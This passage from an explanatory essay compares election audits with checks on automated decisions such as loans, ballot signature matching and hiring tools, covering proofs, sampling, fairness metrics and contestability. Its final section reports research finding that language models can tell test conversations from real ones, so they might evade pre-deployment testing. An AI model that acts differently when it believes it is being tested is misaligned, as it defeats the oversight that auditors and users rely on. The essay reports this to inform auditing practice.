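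If the department could choose s after the dice roll, it could try one number after another until a favored applicant won. About 460 attempts would give it a 99 percent chance of success. Because it must commit to s first, it gets only one attempt. Whoever rolls the dice can't steer the result either without knowing s. Because s stays secret, outsiders also can't work out who else won.

A program that favored early entries, as the faulty one did in 2011, could not produce valid proofs under this scheme. But the proofs don't show whether the entries are genuine. The department could invent applicants or enter an official's friend fifty times, so someone would still have to check the list, much as a compliance audit checks for extra ballots. Kroll and colleagues also point out that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

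### When the rule is a learned model

Outsiders can read the lottery program and agree that it describes a fair draw, and they can judge a program that adds up votes in the same way. In both cases P defines the correct outcome, so a proof that z = P(x, w) proves that the outcome is correct. But P may be wrong when it is a machine-learning model, because the model gets its rule from data, sometimes in ways that, as Kroll and colleagues note, no human can explain.

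Suppose a bank uses a scoring model to reject an application, having committed to both the model and the applicant's file. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced the rejection from the committed file. The proof is still valid if the bank trained the model on faulty records, or if the file lists a debt that the applicant has already repaid. An adversary who corrupted the model before the bank committed to it could change thousands of decisions, and every proof would still pass. For a learned model, the proof is therefore similar to confirming that a voting machine runs its certified software, which Rivest did not accept as a substitute for checking the result.

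A zero-knowledge proof is still a better check than the software fingerprint used on voting machines, because it ties a particular decision to a particular model, while the fingerprint shows only that the approved program is on the machine. The bank could not secretly use a harsher model for some applicants or switch models when inspectors arrived. Anyone who later tests the model for fairness would know that it was the one that made the decisions. Kroll and colleagues intended their tools to ensure that this evidence exists when someone reviews the decisions.

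The main practical obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took just under 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues reduced the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to less than 25 seconds. They were concerned about companies that charge for a large model and secretly run a cheaper one. Without a proof, one pass through either model takes a fraction of a second on suitable hardware. The leading commercial models are far larger than both.

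Random sampling could reduce the number of proofs needed. A company could commit to all its inputs and outputs, and auditors could then pick at random which ones it has to prove. The arithmetic is the same as for altered ballot scans, so a sample of 150 would very likely expose a company that used the wrong model for 2 percent of its outputs, because it would have no valid proof for those. At 15 minutes each, the 150 proofs would take about 38 hours.

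## Automated decisions about people

A cryptographic proof can show which model rejected a loan application, but not whether the rejection was right. Judging that requires evidence about the applicant. Election officials in many states make a similar kind of decision when they compare the signature on a mailed ballot's envelope with one on file before counting the ballot. Some use software to do it.

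### A signature-matching pilot in North Carolina

North Carolina tried signature-matching software in ten counties, on absentee ballots from its 2024 primary. The director of the state elections board set out the procedure in *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (Brinson Bell, 2024). If the software matched the signature on an envelope to the voter's record, nobody checked further. If it didn't, the county board compared the signatures in an open meeting and voted. The pilot was only an evaluation, so it could not affect whether any ballot counted.

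The software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, or about 11 percent, according to Carolina Public Press. Human reviewers upheld only six of those results. In Rowan County, the software flagged 24 of 308 signatures, and reviewers upheld one. The flagged voters there had an average age of 67. The county's elections director said their handwriting had become shakier but still resembled the signatures on file. The software also had trouble comparing ink signatures with those voters had made on electronic pads.

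The software may have been right in some of the 233 cases, because the boards had to presume that each signature was genuine. They could reject one only if it differed from every signature on file in multiple, significant and obvious ways, so a decent forgery might pass. The pilot also couldn't measure how many forgeries the software accepted, because nobody reviewed the 1,996 matches. If 2 percent of those matches were bad, a random sample of 150 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one, although reviewers would still have had to recognize it.

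The pilot cost more than $450,000. Jay DeLancy, an activist who had recommended the technology to lawmakers in 2018, concluded from the results that it would not work for elections. In July 2026 a state Senate committee removed a planned study of signature matching from an elections bill, and the governor vetoed the bill in August, according to the UNC School of Government's *Election Law Changes*.

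### Why a ballot audit cannot find a rejected envelope

If officials had treated the software's decisions as final, 239 ballots would have stayed in their envelopes, and an audit of the count would not have revealed the problem. After the March 2026 primary, North Carolina's auditors compared hand and machine counts for 200 randomly chosen groups of ballots. The counts differed in five groups, by one or two votes each, according to *Post Election Audit Report March 2026* (2026). Both counts include only ballots that officials have accepted, so they can match perfectly while other ballots remain in rejected envelopes. Risk-limiting audits and full hand counts have the same limitation.

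A compliance audit could confirm that the accepted and rejected envelopes add up to the number received. To find out whether a rejection was right, someone would have to examine the envelope again or ask the voter. That question has a definite answer, since the voter either signed the envelope or did not, but the question of whether a hiring decision was right often has none.

### The four-fifths rule

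Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results, according to *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law does not set a pass mark. *Local Law 144* (2023), a technical paper on the law's metrics, gives the usual benchmark as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which flags ratios below 0.8.

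Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 40 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails. It would have passed if it had selected 48 people from group B, but the rule doesn't identify which eight of that group's 160 rejected applicants the tool should have selected. It would also have passed if it had rejected ten more people from group A and selected no one new.

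A perfect ratio wouldn't show that the tool chose well, either, since a lottery that picked 30 percent of each group would also produce one. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that auditors can calculate the ratio without knowing who was qualified, which makes it practical but also means that equal ratios cannot confirm that the tool treated individuals without bias.

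The ratio of 0.67 is exact for these 400 people, but it is a less certain guide to how the tool will treat others. A tool that just met the rule in the long run, selecting 30 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B, would still produce a ratio of 0.67 or lower in about one in seven batches of 400 applicants.

### A risk-limiting audit for fairness

*Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a senior thesis at Princeton, adapts the election method to this problem. The auditor samples decisions until there is strong evidence that the tool meets the four-fifths rule. On real employment data collected for Local Law 144, the method detected every violation. But in the version that compares several groups, confirming that a tool was fair required an average of 66 percent of the data.

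A rough calculation shows why a fairness audit can require so much more data than an election audit. Let p₁ be group A's selection rate and p₂ be group B's. The tool's margin, D = p₂ − 0.8p₁, is the amount by which group B's rate exceeds the minimum. The random variation in the sample depends on V = p₂(1 − p₂) + 0.64p₁(1 − p₁). At a 5 percent risk limit, the auditor needs about 6V/D² applicants from each group. In an election where the winner has 60 percent of the vote, D = 0.1 and V = 0.25, so the auditor needs about 150 ballots.

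| Selection rates of groups A and B | Impact ratio | Applicants needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 1.0 | about 570 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.9 | about 2,200 |
| 30% and 25% | 0.83 | about 19,000 |
| 3% and 3% | 1.0 | about 8,000 |

Auditing a tool that treats both groups equally still takes several times as much checking as auditing an election won by a comfortable margin. If the tool selects few people, the auditor needs records from thousands of applicants, because most records are rejections, which provide little information about the ratio. Small groups require an even larger pool. If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, finding 570 of its members takes a pool of 28,500. Many employers don't have that many applicants, so the auditor ends up examining most of the records.

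The cost of this depends on the records. Software can read a complete spreadsheet for almost nothing, but the work becomes expensive if the auditor has to request each record separately, establish each applicant's race and sex, or ask an expert to reconsider each application.

### Starting from the presumption of fairness

A ballot audit starts from the assumption that the reported result is wrong until the sample shows otherwise. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a model is fair and look for evidence that it isn't. In their basic test, a model is fair if it has equal rates for both groups.

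They describe the test as a series of bets by a skeptic who starts with one dollar. Each round takes one decision from each group. In the hiring example, she could place bets that gain 25 percent of her money if the tool selects only the applicant from group A and lose 25 percent if it selects only the one from group B. If it selects both or neither, her money stays the same. With a fair tool, her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, for the same reason as in a ballot-polling audit. With selection rates of 30 and 20 percent, she needs about 225 rounds on average to reach 20 dollars, but the example has only enough applicants for 200.

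Here, though, the 5 percent is the chance of judging a fair tool unfair, not of letting a wrong outcome stand. If the skeptic never reaches 20 dollars, the tool may be fair or she may have too little data. The method is therefore more useful to a regulator who has to prove a violation than to one who has to certify that a tool is fair.

It also allows continuous monitoring. When Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds in an experiment on census data, their method detected the change. Smaller gaps between groups take longer to detect, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. If the law tolerates a gap of a certain size, the number of rounds depends on how far the real gap exceeds that size.

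*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measures how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the auditor could query a model up to 4,000 times. With a gap of about 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 queries. With a gap of about 9 points, it needed about 2,400 and reached no verdict in 25 to 30 percent of runs. When the auditor could see the model's raw scores instead of just its yes-or-no answers, the 2,400 queries fell to about 700.

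### Which standard counts as fair?

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also applied a second standard, equal opportunity. It compares the share of men earning more than $50,000 whom the model correctly identified with the same share for women. On one dataset, a model trained to equalize overall prediction rates had a gap of 0.4 points by the first standard and 32 points by the second.

The same model therefore passes one test easily and badly fails the other. More data would not settle which standard is right, because both gaps were calculated on the complete test data. In an election, the law defines what counts as a vote and the candidate with the most votes wins, but there is no comparable agreement about what makes a hiring tool fair.

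Equal opportunity also requires the auditor to know the right answer for each person. Income data include that answer, but employers seldom learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Even with the right answers, the auditor in the experiment reached no verdict in 70 to 80 percent of runs when the gap was about 8 points, close to the 5-point tolerance.

### Records from the audited company

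A hiring audit has no equivalent of the sealed ballot box, because the employer often supplies the records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company could manipulate an audit dataset to appear to meet a fairness standard, and studies statistical tests that might expose the manipulation. In the paper's hiring example, the company would only have to change eight of the 400 records from "rejected" to "selected". It could also delete the records of 34 rejected applicants from group B.

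The auditor could check the records with the applicants, who know whether the company selected them. An auditor who contacted 150 of the 400 at random would have about a 98 percent chance of reaching at least one of the eight whose records were false. This doesn't work for deleted applicants, because their names aren't on the list the auditor draws from. To detect deletions, the company would have to commit to the full list before the audit and let applicants confirm that they are on it, as in the visa lottery.

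Auditors could submit their own applications instead of relying on the company's records. But the company could show them a fair model and switch models after the audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues examined this tactic, assuming that the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries because the auditor could repeat them. They proved that if the model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries works better than random sampling. The auditor can't infer from such a model's answer about one applicant how it will treat another. An auditor who tested a tenth of each group would rule out only a tenth of the range of possible gaps between the groups. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, as in the bank example, would prevent the switch.

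### Harm before the audit ends

Officials can audit an election before the winner takes office, but a hiring tool's rejections take effect immediately. Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year. If the tool in the example handled 400 applicants a week, the shortfall of eight people would grow to more than 400 over the year. By then other people would have the jobs. The employer couldn't correct the old decisions, because the ratio doesn't show which applicants lost out.

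If the employer released its decisions as it made them, the skeptic's bets would, at that rate, expose the difference early in the second week on average. That would prevent most of the later harm, but it wouldn't identify the people the tool had already wrongly rejected.

### The right to challenge a decision

Those people could come forward themselves. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that anyone affected by an automated government decision should be able to challenge it effectively. They call this contestability. Appel and Stark use "contestable" more narrowly, for voting systems. The 2024 recommendations followed a workshop that January with officials, companies, academics and advocates.

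Landau and colleagues say that the government should tell people when it has used an automated system and explain the decision clearly enough for them to contest it. The agency also has to keep the data and the model version so that it can reproduce the decision. People should be able to present relevant facts that the software ignored. If the law provides treatment on grounds of "medical necessity", for example, a patient should be able to show necessity in ways the program did not consider. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming their software is a trade secret.

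This supplies evidence about a particular person from outside the company's records, which a statistical audit lacks. Absentee voting already has a procedure of this kind. Hayes (2026), in *Numbered Memo 2021-03*, tells North Carolina's county boards to check returned envelopes within one business day. Voters can correct some faults with a document or a signed statement. For other faults, the board issues a new ballot if there is time. The memo cites a 2020 federal ruling that due process requires a chance to fix such problems. The signature pilot didn't need a correction procedure because it affected no ballots, but Brinson Bell asked the counties to suggest one for future use.

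A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position than a voter, who knows whether they signed the ballot envelope. The applicant may be able to prove that the software overlooked a degree, but usually can't see how it treated other candidates. Landau and colleagues also warn that people with low incomes often can't afford a lawyer or time off work to pursue an appeal.

One proposal is that agencies treat a high rate of challenges as a sign that the system may be flawed. A low rate is much less informative. Few participants in the Michigan ballot-marking experiment reported altered printouts without prompting, and a rejected applicant has less information for spotting an error than they did. No one will appeal a mistake in their favor, either. Challenges can correct individual decisions, but a random audit is still necessary to find errors that nobody reports.

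### A second AI as the checker

It would be cheaper to have another AI system review each decision, or to let several vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this idea at Apple with nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

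If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was actually right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

To calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth, Kohli uses the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Even a huge panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. Two further datasets gave similar results, and on both the best single model beat the panel.

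The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, and people also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to hiring. But AI models can share faults, as voting machines from different vendors can. If several models learned from similar hiring records, they might all undervalue the same applicants.

Evidence of a different kind may help more than another model. According to elmerdata's blog post, Yang Shu's *9 Judges, 2 Votes* (August 2026) reported that an outside check, such as running a test suite on code, raised a panel's accuracy by 10 to 23 percentage points when its members were split, but made no difference otherwise. For a job application, the closest equivalent might be asking a university to confirm a degree.

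### Testing before use

Another way to save effort is to test a tool before anyone relies on it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) presents AI agents with invented people whose names suggest different groups, then measures whether the agents treat the groups differently. According to the paper, passing is necessary but not sufficient, because an audit of the tool in use would examine decisions about real applicants, borrowers or patients.

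Malicious voting software could evade parallel testing by cheating only after it receives a secret signal. An AI model may not need a signal if it can detect the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test, even though detection does not prove that the model will behave differently in use. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling decisions that the tool has already made about real applicants, since there is then no separate test to detect.
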